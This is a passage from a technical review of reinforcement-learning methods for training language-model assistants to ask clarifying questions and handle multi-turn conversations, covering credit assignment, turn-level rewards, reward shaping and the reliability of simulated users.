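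The three tasks were editing a document towards a target article, writing code and solving hard mathematics problems, and GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. Wu and colleagues compared their trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B with the same model given a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions. The version trained with DPO on fresh conversations raised similarity to the target article from 35.0 to 36.8, the share of code that passed its tests from 11.0% to 13.0%, and accuracy in mathematics from 12.5% to 16.5%. The paper's headline figure of 18.5% better task performance is an average of relative gains; the absolute gains are 2 to 4 points.

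The interactivity rating rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100 in document editing, but this is less impressive because the reward included such a rating. A more useful comparison keeps the reward fixed and changes only how far ahead it is applied. In document editing, scoring simulated later turns gave better documents, shorter conversations and higher interactivity than scoring only the immediate reply.

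Wu and colleagues also had 201 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk write documents with an assistant. Compared with models trained in the usual way, the new one raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. This is stronger evidence than the simulated results because neither the users nor the ratings came from a language model.

*Learning to Clarify* (2024) focuses more narrowly on the choice between asking and answering. Its method, action-based contrastive self-training (ACT), uses conversations in which each turn is labeled with the right action. The model writes a reply, and a classifier identifies the reply's action. If the action is wrong, the reply becomes the rejected half of a training pair. If it is right, the model continues the conversation with a simulated user until it gives an answer. The whole continuation becomes the preferred half if that answer is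 close enough to the correct one, and the rejected half otherwise. The model trains on these pairs much as in DPO.

ACT gives a clear signal about whether to ask or answer, but that signal depends on the labels. If a turn is labelled "answer", the method penalises a question even when asking would have led to a better result. The label is also the same for every user, however much they mind being asked.

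### Putting a price on questions

Users do differ in this. Someone who is driving can't skim a long reply that covers four readings of their request, and someone at a desk may prefer that reply to a question. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, train one model for all such users by writing the penalties into its prompt. The reward is

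R = accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (words in the final answer)

with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. A question that raises expected accuracy by 10 points is worth asking if α is 2, but not if it is 20. Covering several readings at the expense of 20 extra words loses 2 points if β is 0.1 and 100 points if β is 5.

In the experiments, Gemma 2 9B played both the assistant and the user. The assistant could answer one interpretation of the question, answer several, or ask one clarifying question first. The data included 1,776 factual questions from AmbigQA and 3,744 questions from PACIFIC about financial documents that only the assistant could see. For each question, the program sampled 192 conversations with different penalties and user intents.

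Imitating the best conversations would teach the model to guess, because a lucky guess scores as high as a correct answer and avoids the penalty for asking a question. Berant and colleagues therefore first find the sequence of actions with the highest average reward over all the intents. They then select the best conversation for each intent from those that follow this sequence. "Cancel A at once" can become a training example only if it has the highest average reward over customers who want A and customers who want B.

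The trained model responded to the penalty for questions as it should. The table compares how often it asked questions on AmbigQA with the rates for two larger models, which received the penalties in their prompts but had no extra training.

| Penalty per question | Gemma 2 9B, trained | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.8% | 23.6% | 33.9% |
| 2 | 42.7% | 34.2% | 29.8% |
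| 20 | 18.3% | 49.6% | 22.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions as the penalty for asking rose. Gemini 3 Flash changed its behaviour in the right direction, but most of its answers covered several readings, even when the penalty per word was high. The trained model's rate of asking varied smoothly even at penalties not used in training, lying between its rates at the neighbouring values.

On ambiguous PACIFIC questions, the trained model earned an average reward of 54.3, compared with 45.5 for always asking and 42.4 for always answering directly. Its lead was smaller on AmbigQA, where it scored 6.6 and a model fine-tuned to answer directly scored 3.6. Prompted models, including the two Gemini models, scored −15 or below on AmbigQA, mainly because long answers sharply reduce the reward when β is 5.

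The model was better at controlling how often it asked overall than at choosing when to ask. When raising the penalty from 0 to 20 changed the best action for a question, the model made the right change 45% of the time on AmbigQA and 62% on PACIFIC. Zhang and colleagues' models had the same weakness.

### Reinforcement learning in simulated settings

*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO to train models on whole conversations. It has eight environments, each with a simulated user and fixed rules for awarding points. In one, the assistant plans a trip for a user with unstated preferences. In another, it has to draw out the details missing from a vague request. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on five of the environments and used the other three only for testing.

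Qian and colleagues first trained the models to imitate conversations in which GPT-4o played both sides. Without this phase, the models stopped improving early in reinforcement learning, at a lower level of performance. For reinforcement learning, they sampled eight conversations of up to 16 turns for each task. The environments award points during the conversation, so the score depends on more than the final outcome. The researchers tried both a plain sum of the points and a discounted sum in which early points count for more. They also tried several ways of dividing credit for the score among turns, and giving every turn in a conversation the same credit worked best.

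The table compares the best version with the untrained 4B model and with GPT-4o. Scores for vague requests can exceed 1 because they are the sum of points from several turns.

| Environment | Used in training | 4B, untrained | 4B, trained | 8B, trained | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | yes | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Uncovering a hidden story | yes | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
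| Finding a number rule | yes | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Customer service with tools | yes | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Persuasion | yes | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Vague requests | no | 1.74 | 1.81 | 1.82 | 1.90 |
| Guessing what the user has in mind | no | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Answering with web search | no | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Average over all test cases | | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.44 |

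On average, both trained models beat GPT-4o, but travel planning makes up 471 of the 1,010 test cases and accounts for much of the lead. In the three new environments, the 4B model improved little. Its largest gain there was in the guessing game, with five more correct guesses out of 41. The environment with vague requests is closest to the problem of latent intent, and the score there hardly changed. The models clearly learned the tasks they practised, but there is little evidence that they learned a general skill at finding out what users want. The gains over the untrained model also include the benefit of imitating GPT-4o.

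Using the discounted sum instead of the plain one raised the 8B model's average from 0.51 to 0.57 and the 4B model's from 0.47 to 0.53. Training also kept conversations useful for longer. The best 8B model earned its last points after 6.6 turns on average, compared with 3.4 for GPT-4o and 2.3 for the untrained 4B model.

### What the training changes

A model can learn to keep making progress for more turns without making better choices at each turn. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between these two kinds of improvement. Its four tasks are writing code, calling tools, querying databases and crossing a grid in FrozenLake. None involves a user with a hidden intent, but the training loop is the same as for dialogue.

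The first experiment varied the number of turns the model was allowed. The table shows the percentage of tasks Qwen3-4B completed at least once in eight attempts, with a quarter of the usual number of turns and with the full number.

| Task | Untrained, quarter | GRPO, quarter | Mixed limits, quarter | Untrained, all | GRPO, all | Mixed limits, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
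| Code | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| Tool calls | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| Databases | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |

With all the turns, ordinary GRPO training helped on every task. With a quarter of them, it helped on none.

Zhu and colleagues then put the trained and untrained models in identical situations and compared their next actions. On the grid, they calculated the exact value of each move, and in coding they counted the tests the new code passed. The trained model chose the better action in only 42.8% of situations on the grid and 46.8% in coding. After the researchers inserted an error, these figures rose to 65.7% and 67.3%. Starting from the same errors, the trained model solved 38.5% of the coding tasks, compared with 22.9% for the untrained one. During training on code, the average quality of single steps fell while the final score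 rose.

So the training mostly taught the models to recover from mistakes. An outcome reward is the same whether a model gets a step right the first time or gets it wrong and repairs it, as long as it finishes within the limit. If this carries over to conversation, a trained travel assistant might cancel the wrong booking, read the customer's complaint and then fix the mistake. This works only if the customer notices the mistake while it can still be undone.

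The "mixed limits" columns show the results of a remedy called BudgetMix. For each task, the program randomly picks a limit between 10% and 100% of the usual number of turns, shows the model how many remain, and gives no reward for unfinished work, so the model has to get more steps right the first time. This raised success under tight limits without lowering it under loose ones. Training could also use simulated users with different levels of patience, much as Berant and colleagues vary the penalty for asking a question.

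### Changing the format instead of the weights

Developers train models heavily on multi-step tasks, in which the model calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. A conversation has the same structure, but the model receives it in a different format. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether presenting dialogue as tool use, without changing the model's weights, would bring out abilities the model already has. In their protocol, the model sends each message by calling a tool, and the other person's reply comes back as the tool's result. The model also keeps its private reasoning from earlier turns, which the ordinary chat format in their comparison drops.

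The table compares this protocol with ordinary chat in which the model also reasons before each message. In the price negotiation, the model plays the buyer. A margin of 1 means it got its target price, and 0 means that the price was halfway between the two sides' targets or that there was no deal.

| Outcome | Qwen3.8-Flash, chat | Qwen3.8-Flash, tool format | DeepSeek-v4-Flash, chat | DeepSeek-v4-Flash, tool format |
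|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social goals reached (0–10) | 8.19 | 8.66 | 8.09 | 8.41 |
| Emotional support, overall (0–4) | 1.69 | 1.90 | 1.72 | 1.92 |
| Donation obtained (of $2) | $0.68 | $0.76 | $0.67 | $0.69 |
| Buyer's margin | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.51 |

All eight results improved, although DeepSeek's gain in donations was no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The models also wrote 42% to 82% fewer reasoning tokens per decision. Keeping the earlier reasoning doesn't explain all of the improvement, because Qwen still did better with the tool format than in an ordinary chat that also kept its reasoning.

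The tool format changed how the models asked questions. Chen and colleagues compared 18 emotional-support conversations in the tool format with 18 in ordinary chat. The models drew out new information with a targeted question in 13 of the tool-format conversations and 2 of the ordinary ones. They used that information to give concrete help in their next reply in 7 of the tool-format conversations and none of the ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues took these conversations from three scenarios they picked because the tool format had done well in them, so the counts illustrate what changed but exaggerate how often it happens.

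Apart from emotional support, these tasks mostly test how well a model pursues a goal of its own, such as a low price or a large donation. They are less informative about how well it serves a user whose goal it has to discover. The tool format also doesn't always help. Qian and colleagues put two existing tests behind a tool interface without changing the data or scoring, and even the best commercial models of 2025 scored substantially lower than in the original format. Newer models may have had more practice with tools. The two interfaces also differ, since the one in *UserRL* makes the model classify each move as talking, searching or answering.

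## How is the final reward divided among the turns?

Most of the training described so far scores a whole conversation and applies that score equally to everything the assistant wrote. This worked best for Qian and colleagues, although it rewards good and bad turns alike. Credit assignment is the task of working out how much each turn contributed to the outcome.

Suppose a training program samples four conversations with a customer who wants booking B cancelled. Each conversation scores 1 if the assistant cancels B and 0 otherwise. Two succeed, so the scores have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, and GRPO gives every token the assistant wrote an advantage of +1 in the two successful conversations and −1 in the other two.

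| What the assistant does | Score | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|
| Asks "Which booking?" and cancels B | 1 | +1 |
| Asks "Why are you cancelling?", then "Which booking?", and cancels B | 1 | +1 |
| Asks "Which booking?", gets the wrong answer "A", and cancels A | 0 | −1 |
| Cancels A without asking | 0 | −1 |

The tokens in "Why are you cancelling?" get +1, even though the customer's reason doesn't help identify which booking they mean. "Which booking?" gets +1 in two conversations and −1 in another, where the customer happened to give the wrong answer.

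These errors even out, but only after many conversations. The useless question turns up in failed conversations about as often as in successful ones, so its average advantage is close to zero over thousands of conversations.

### Why a single score is so noisy

The quantity that training needs is the contribution of a message a sent after history h:

A(h, a) = Q(h, a) − V(h)

V(h) is the expected final score if the assistant continues from h as it usually does, and Q(h, a) is the expected final score if its next message is a. If the assistant usually succeeds 80% of the time from h, but 95% of the time after asking "Which booking?", the question contributes Q(h, a) − V(h) = 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15. GRPO estimates this contribution from one final score, and the estimate is poor for three reasons.

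The reward is delayed, so every decision in the conversation has to be judged from one number. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) roughly estimates that in tasks with a yes/no reward, the signal about each action is a hundred times weaker, relative to the noise, with a hundred turns than with one.

Users' replies are also random. Suppose one message leads to success 55% of the time and another 45%. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure 0, the rewards from a pair of conversations, one with each message, can differ by 1, 0 or −1, mostly by luck. Estimating the average gap of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 200 pairs.

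Finally, the conversations in a group share a history only until the assistant's first message. By the third message, one customer may have named the booking while another is still explaining their travel plans. Suppose a good message raises a conversation's chance of success from 20% to 40%. If the group has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, that message's average advantage is 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2. A careless message that lowers the chance from 90% to 70% has an average advantage of +0.4. The good message would compare well with other messages sent from the same position, but training rarely reaches the same position twice.

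Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Same Luck, Different Choice*, measured how often GRPO's advantages have the wrong sign. They studied a program that answers questions by searching an encyclopedia, and estimated the true contribution of 1,036 of its decisions by running each one 128 times. Among decisions that changed the chance of success by at least 5 percentage points, 31.8% received an advantage with the wrong sign, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

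One remedy is to replay an episode with one decision changed and all the later random numbers kept the same. If the change makes no difference, the replay usually ends as the original did and the decision gets no credit, whereas an independent rerun might end differently by luck. With this method, the credit had the wrong sign in 6.9% of cases, compared with 21.7% for reruns with new random numbers. A model with 3 billion parameters averaged 42.7% on seven sets of questions, up from 37.4% with GRPO. The replays added 70% to the text generated in training, but generating even more text through extra GRPO episodes raised the score only to 38.1%.

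The method relies on search tools that always return the same result for the same query. Fixing a simulated user's random numbers could make its replies repeatable too, but nobody can replay a conversation with a real customer.

### Critics that value each turn

A critic is a second network that learns to predict V(h), the expected final score. The change in its prediction over a turn then gives an estimate of the credit for that turn:

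δ_t = r_t + γ · V(h_{t+1}) − V(h_t)

The reward r_t is zero until the dialogue ends. Suppose γ is 1 and the critic estimates the chance of success at 0.8 when the customer writes "cancel my booking". The estimate is still 0.8 after "Why are you cancelling?" and the customer's reply, so that question gets no credit. Asking "Which booking?" and getting a clear answer raises the estimate to 0.95, so that question gets a credit of 0.15. Cancelling the right booking gets the remaining 0.05. Reinforcement learning researchers call this credit, δ_t, the temporal-difference error. The critic learns by moving V(h_t) towards r_t + γ · V(h_{t+1}), so its predictions come to average over the replies of many users.

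Yifei Zhou and colleagues built an early system of this kind, ArCHer, in 2024. It has two levels: a critic that values whole messages and a learner that adjusts the tokens within them. According to Zhang, ordinary training with one reward per episode failed to produce good multi-turn behaviour in their tests, while ArCHer succeeded. Turn-PPO (2025) makes a similar change to PPO, a standard algorithm that trains a critic alongside the policy. Ordinary PPO estimates a value after every token, even halfway through "Which booking?", before the customer has read anything. Turn-PPO instead estimates advantages for whole turns.

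SWEET-RL (2025) gives the critic information that the policy doesn't have, such as the correct final result. In a simulated conversation, this could include the user's latent intent. A critic given the information that the customer wants B can assign a low score to the cancellation of A before the customer complains. The assistant's choices still depend only on the conversation history, and training averages the critic's scores over all the customers who might have written the same words, so the assistant doesn't learn to act on information it lacks. The critic is needed only in training, so the assistant can be used later without access to real users' intents.

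Critics are hard to train on conversations. Wang and colleagues compared a method that uses a critic with two that don't, GRPO and the similar RLOO, which compares each conversation with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In simulated medical consultations, the model trained with a critic reached a diagnosis score of 58.4 out of 100, against 66.4 for GRPO and 65.1 for RLOO. It scored between the two in mathematics tutoring and beat both only in document writing. But their critic estimated a value for every token, so this is weak evidence against critics that estimate a value for each whole turn.

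### Judges that score each turn

A language model can also read a finished conversation and estimate how much each turn mattered. In the version that Wang and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-14B divides a total weight of 1 among the turns, and each turn's reward is its weight times the final score. For example, a model might give "Why are you cancelling?" a weight of 0.05 and "Which booking?" a weight of 0.6.

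Over three tasks and two training algorithms, the judge raised the task score in four of six comparisons with giving every token the same reward. It lowered the score in the other two, by 0.2 points in tutoring with RLOO and 3.3 points in medical consultations with GRPO. These results are less clear than Wang and colleagues' claim that the judge reliably improved on equal rewards.

A stronger judge would probably do better. Three human experts marked the best and worst assistant turns in each of 32 tutoring, writing or medical conversations, and Gemini 3.0 Pro agreed with 58 of the 64 labels. But a training run requires judging a very large number of conversations, and calling a large commercial model for each one is slow and expensive. The experts also judged the quality of the replies, which can differ from their effect on the outcome, since even a well-worded explanation may not change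 it.

Multiplying the weights by the final score has another drawback. If the conversation fails and scores 0, every turn's reward is 0, however the judge divides the weights. A good question then gets the same reward as a careless cancellation that follows it.

### Shares learned from the outcome

Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization (ITPO), the method that Wang and colleagues propose, learns the turn scores from final outcomes alone. It trains a second copy of the language model as a scorer. The score of turn k compares the probability that the scorer, π_φ, gives each token with the probability from a fixed reference model, π_ref:

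s_k = Σ_tokens in turn k β · log [ π_φ(token) / π_ref(token) ]

β is a scaling constant. With β at 1, a message has a score of 2 if the scorer assigns it 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does. The turn scores are added up, and a function maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the scorer so that this number matches the final reward R. Nobody labels individual turns, but if "Which booking?" appears more often in successful conversations than in failed ones, the scorer can fit the outcomes better by assigning that message a higher probability, which raises its score.

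Plain ITPO uses these scores directly as rewards. Their scale drifts during training, so a second version, Norm-ITPO, turns them into shares of the final reward:

w_k = exp(s_k / η) / Σ_j exp(s_j / η)

reward for turn k = w_k · R

The temperature η controls how evenly the reward is spread. Suppose three turns have scores of 2, 0 and 0, and η is 1. The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 1, which add up to 9.39, so the shares are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 after rounding. If the conversation scored 1, these are also the rewards. At a temperature of 0.5 the first turn would get 0.96, and at a temperature of 10 it would get only 0.38, close to an equal share of 0.33.

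Adding up the token scores in each turn gives a total that is steadier than the individual token scores. In one tutoring conversation, the method's choice of the most important turn settled after about 20 updates and did not change afterward, while the scores of single words such as "with" and "please" kept fluctuating.

The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B with a larger Qwen model playing the user. The first number in each cell is for RLOO and the second for GRPO. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a draft shares with the target document.

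| How the reward is divided | Tutoring (accuracy, %) | Writing (BLEU) | Medical (diagnosis score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same reward for every token | 29.1 / 26.4 | 37.4 / 39.3 | 65.1 / 66.4 |
| Random shares | 30.0 / 26.6 | 37.8 / 38.5 | 63.2 / 62.0 |
| Shares from a judge | 28.9 / 30.6 | 42.3 / 42.5 | 66.8 / 63.1 |
| Learned scores for tokens | 29.8 / 30.2 | 41.0 / 39.5 | 61.4 / 56.4 |
| ITPO | 29.1 / 26.4 | 44.6 / 44.6 | 68.4 / 67.6 |
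| Norm-ITPO | 32.5 / 31.1 | 44.8 / 42.8 | 69.2 / 71.7 |

Norm-ITPO beat the equal reward in all six comparisons, by 3.4 to 7.5 points. Random shares, which contain no information, changed the results by up to 4.5 points, so some of the individual differences could be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for six differences in the same direction. The largest gain Wang and colleagues report for Norm-ITPO, 34.4% in tutoring with RLOO, is in a combined score that deducts about 5 points per thousand tokens. More than half of that gain came from shorter replies and the rest from better accuracy.

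Norm-ITPO's choices matched the experts' on 48 of the 64 best and worst turns, while random choices would match about 16. This is impressive for a scorer given only outcomes, though well short of Gemini's result.

A scorer like this learns which messages tend to accompany success, and those aren't always the messages that cause it. Zhang proves that when text leaves out something relevant to the outcome, it may be impossible to tell from a record of histories, actions and rewards whether an action even helped or harmed. Suppose a travel site trains on logs from human agents who could see each customer's account and asked "Which booking?" only if the customer had two. If every logged conversation ended well, you can't tell from the text what the question contributed. The problem is smaller when the assistant trains on its own conversations, because it chooses its messages from the history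 alone, so messages sent after the same history can be compared fairly.

### Rewards for informative replies

When the right answer is known during training, a program can check whether a user's reply brought the assistant closer to it. IGPO (2025), designed for search agents, rewards each turn by how much it raises the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. InfoPO (2026) instead measures how much the user's feedback changes what the model is about to do. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* uses the same general idea in CIGAsk, a method that trains a model to ask about ambiguous questions.

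One of its test questions is "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?", asked about a table with figures for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked "Could you provide more context?", got the question repeated back, and answered wrongly. The trained model asked which period the user meant, was told 2019, and gave the right figure.

CIGAsk compares the probability of the right answer y* with and without the user's reply:

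IG = log P_ref(y* | history, question, reply) − log P_ref(y* | history, question)

If the reply "2019" raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the question's gain is log(0.8 / 0.2) = log 4 = 1.39 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. If the reply repeats the original question, the probability hardly changes and the gain is close to zero. Both probabilities are calculated with the assistant's question included, so a good guess in the question doesn't add to the gain. The program limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2 nats, multiplies it by 0.3, and standardises it against the gains of the other questions in the group.

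P_ref comes from a frozen copy of the model, whereas the probabilities in IGPO and InfoPO come from the model in training. When P_ref came from the model in training instead, the F1 score for the model's answers fell from 79.5 to 60.7 out of 100, and it asked about only 23% of ambiguous questions. Training can then change the reward by changing these probabilities, even if the model doesn't ask better questions.

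The information reward measures nothing unless the model asks a clarifying question. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on about 1,300 example conversations with clarifying questions, but it still never asked one in the test. They therefore added a bonus at the end of each conversation, based on whether annotators had labelled the user's question ambiguous.

| | Assistant asks | Assistant answers directly |
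|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

All the conversations in a group start from the same question, so only the difference between the two columns matters. It is 0.6 for an ambiguous question and 0.3 for a clear one. Failing to ask when the question is ambiguous therefore loses twice as much of the bonus as asking when it is clear. Before GRPO rescales the rewards, asking earns a higher expected bonus whenever the question has more than a one-in-three chance of being ambiguous.

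The researchers tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,952 questions about financial documents, with GPT-4o simulating the user. They also removed one or both of the extra rewards.

| Extra rewards | F1, all questions | F1, where the model asked | Asked, ambiguous | Asked, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 | 65.7 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Information gain | 73.6 | 73.3 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Bonus | 74.4 | 70.0 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
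| Both | 79.5 | 76.8 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

With both rewards, the model asked for clarification on about 87% of ambiguous questions and 26% of clear ones. Only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so at these rates roughly six in ten of its clarifying questions would be unnecessary. The method doesn't always produce so many unnecessary questions. Gemma 2 9B, trained the same way, asked for clarification on about 81% of ambiguous questions and only 3% of clear ones, with an F1 score of 77.4.

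The model clearly learns to ask because of the bonus. Without it, the model also more often asked a question and then answered it itself before the user could reply. The information reward seems to improve the model's questions, though the third column scores each model on a different set of questions, since each model chose when to ask. This reward also made the model ask more often, with almost as large an increase when the user's question was clear as when it was ambiguous. This is expected, because the reward is higher for informative replies and doesn't account for whether the user minds giving them.

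The differences in F1 are uncertain because each figure comes from a single training run. F1 was 70.2 with a bonus of 0.1, lower than with no bonus, and 70.3 with a bonus of 0.5. Scores at neighbouring settings differ by as much as nine points, which may be partly due to chance.

IGPO scored slightly higher than GRPO in the search tests by Surio and colleagues. The smaller model averaged 38.7% with IGPO and 37.4% with GRPO, and the larger one averaged 43.1% and 42.0%. Doubling the number of GRPO episodes produced about half of that gain.

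### Which turn rewards leave the best policy unchanged?

Extra rewards can change what the assistant learns to do. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell gave a well-known example in 1999. Earlier researchers had rewarded a program for steering a simulated bicycle towards a goal but had not penalised it for steering away, so it learned to ride in circles.

Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to avoid this. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and add to every step from s to s′ the reward

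F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The same policies then remain optimal. When γ is 1, each potential is added when the agent enters a state and subtracted when it leaves, so the extra rewards in an episode add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start). The potential at the end is set to zero, and the agent can't influence where it starts, so every policy's total reward changes by the same amount. Conversely, for any extra reward that doesn't have this form, there is some problem in which it makes the wrong policy optimal.

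In the models considered here, the assistant can't change the user's hidden intent or the right answer, so the state can include them. A potential function can therefore depend on them even though the assistant never sees them.

*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for search agents that is close to this form. After each tool call, a frozen model calculates how surprising the right answer is, measured as the average negative log probability per token. A turn that halves this surprise receives a reward of log 2. The sum of the basic rewards depends only on the first and last histories, so padding the search with useless steps doesn't increase it.

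| Turn reward | Does it meet the conditions? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE, basic version | Partly | It is a difference of potentials, but the potential at the end isn't zero |
| IGPO | Partly | The same, and its potential also changes as the model trains |
| InfoPO | No | A change in what the model plans to do isn't a difference of fixed potentials |
| ITPO | No | It depends on the wording of the message, and the scorer keeps changing |
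| Judge's shares, Norm-ITPO | No | They divide the final reward, and some versions credit a turn only with its own share |
| CIGAsk, information gain | No | It subtracts the value of the question without a reply, not the value of the earlier history |
| CIGAsk, bonus | No | It pays for asking as such |

The end condition matters for TRACE because an agent that finds the evidence but then answers wrongly still keeps its turn rewards. The reward can also favour turns that barely affect the outcome. For example, if the answer is one token and we ignore a small constant in the formula, raising the answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.99 earns more than raising it from 0.2 to 0.8. Tao and colleagues also credit each turn with part of the progress made over the next few turns and part of the final result, and they acknowledge that the total reward then no longer depends only on the values at the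 start and end.

Norm-ITPO's shares add up to the final reward, so a method that credits each message with the whole conversation's total would keep the same optimal policy. But in the versions based on GRPO and RLOO, each message gets only its own turn's share. Suppose the assistant can cancel A at once, which succeeds 80% of the time, or ask first, which always succeeds. Cancelling takes one turn, so its message gets the full reward, an average of 0.8. Asking takes two turns, so with equal shares the question gets 0.5. Training would favour cancelling, although asking succeeds more often. The question needs a share above 0.8 for training to favour asking, and the learned scores may not produce one.

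In CIGAsk, the limits on the information reward create a small version of the bicycle problem. If one reply raises the right answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.8 and the next lowers it back to 0.2, the gains are +1.39 and −1.39 nats. The program limits the loss to −0.5, so the two questions together earn 0.89 nats even though the probability ends where it started. Standardising the rewards can also give a useful question a negative advantage. If the only two questions in a group earn 1.39 and 0.5 nats, their information advantages become +1 and −1.

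The bonus deliberately changes the objective. If only the bonus and the F1 score (from 0 to 1) count, the best policy asks for clarification when a question is ambiguous, even if asking lowers F1 by up to 0.6. When a question is clear, the policy asks only if this raises F1 by more than 0.3. A designer may want such a policy, but should set the bonus with these trade-offs in mind.

A reward that fails these conditions can still speed up learning if it points roughly in the right direction, as the results of Norm-ITPO and CIGAsk suggest. The theorem concerns the best possible policy, and a few hundred updates of a small model don't get close to that policy.

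### Penalties for bad turns

The simplest turn reward is a penalty for obviously bad behaviour. *C3* (Jian, Pan and colleagues, October 2026) tested this on agents that search for answers or shop online, not on conversations with users. Fixed rules flagged invalid tool calls and repeated searches. In one training run, 29% of the tokens in flagged turns had a positive advantage, so training was making some of the bad behaviour more likely.

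Penalising the flagged turns didn't consistently help. With PPO, the average score on seven sets of questions was 47.8% without turn penalties and 47.1% with them. Repeated searches were rare with or without the penalties, but about three times as common with them. In the shopping task, the penalised agent's success rate rose to 69% and then fell to 11%. By then, its reasoning was so long that 86% of its responses hit the length limit, a fault the rules didn't cover.

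Jian and colleagues suggest that the penalties affect turns other than the ones at fault, because PPO passes rewards through its critic before it calculates the advantages. Their method, C3, uses the same rules but leaves the rewards unchanged. After the training algorithm calculates the advantages, C3 makes the positive ones in flagged turns negative and multiplies them by the model's confidence in the action and the severity of the fault. For example, an advantage of 0.5 on a nearly repeated search, with a confidence of 0.9 and a severity of 0.5, becomes −0.225.

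This raised the average score to 50.2%, though about two thirds of the gain came from one of the seven sets. The shopping agent's success rate fell only from 66% to 61% late in training. The appendix also suggests that the ordinary PPO run subtracted the same penalties from its final score. If so, the comparison shows that moving the penalties to individual turns didn't help, but it is weaker evidence on whether to use penalties at all.

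A conversation needs more careful rules than a search. Repeating a search returns the same pages, but asking "Which booking?" a second time can be worthwhile when the customer's answers are unreliable. A rule against repetition would penalise that second question.

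## How far can simulated users be trusted?

Most of the training and testing described so far used a program, called a user simulator, in place of the customer. In the POMDP, the simulator supplies P(o | g, a), the probability that a user with intent g sends the message o after the assistant's action a. It determines both how users behave and what their messages reveal about their intent. If simulated customers always answer "Which booking?" correctly, training optimizes the policy for those customers, and it may work poorly for anyone else.

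### From agendas to prompted models

Researchers on spoken dialogue first wrote their user simulators by hand. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) traces the usual design to 2007 work by Jost Schatzmann, Steve Young and colleagues. The simulated user has a goal and an agenda, which is a list of pending actions that determines its next move. A traveller's agenda might contain "ask to cancel", "name booking B" and "ask about a refund". From about 2016, neural networks replaced parts of these handwritten simulators, and most recent studies prompt a chat model to play the user.

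A simulated user's prompt usually includes the true intent. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous questions, they used GPT-4o-mini as the user. In its prompt, they gave the intended meaning and instructed it to answer in one sentence, or to call a question irrelevant if the background information didn't answer it.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, which trains models with the CIGAsk method, uses a simulator with stricter rules. GPT-4o plays the user and must not mention any numbers, so that it can't give away the answer to a financial question. It may supply only the one detail the assistant asked for, in under 20 words, and must push back if the question is vague.

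The simulated user's prompt forbade useful replies to vague questions, such as the untrained model's "Could you provide more context?" Many people would have answered "I mean 2019". The rule encourages the model to learn to ask specific questions, but it probably exaggerates how badly vague ones work with people.

### How a simulator distorts the rate of asking

Suppose simulated customers always answer correctly, never leave and never correct a mistake, and the assistant can ask only one question. Under the payoffs used so far, asking is best when the assistant gives the more likely booking a probability below 0.95. If this probability is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 across requests, the assistant learns to ask in 90% of conversations. The table shows how often it should ask if real customers behave differently.

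| What real customers do | Asking is best below a belief of | Best rate of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer correctly, like the simulator | 0.95 | 90% |
| Brush off one question in five | 0.94 | 88% |
| Leave after one question in ten | 0.90 | 80% |
| Give a wrong answer one time in ten | 0.85 | 70% |

A customer who brushes off a question does the least harm, because the assistant loses one point and can still act on its best guess. Wrong answers do more harm, because an assistant trained on perfect answers will cancel whichever booking the customer names, even if it had strong evidence for the other one. The table doesn't cover customers who haven't decided which trip to give up, since no answer is correct yet.

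A simulated user that reveals its intent too readily causes other errors. If it opens with "cancel booking B", the assistant has nothing to clarify and learns never to ask. If it names the booking in reply to any question, "Why are you cancelling?" works as well as "Which booking?" In that case the assistant still asks 90% of the time, but training doesn't teach it to prefer the useful question.

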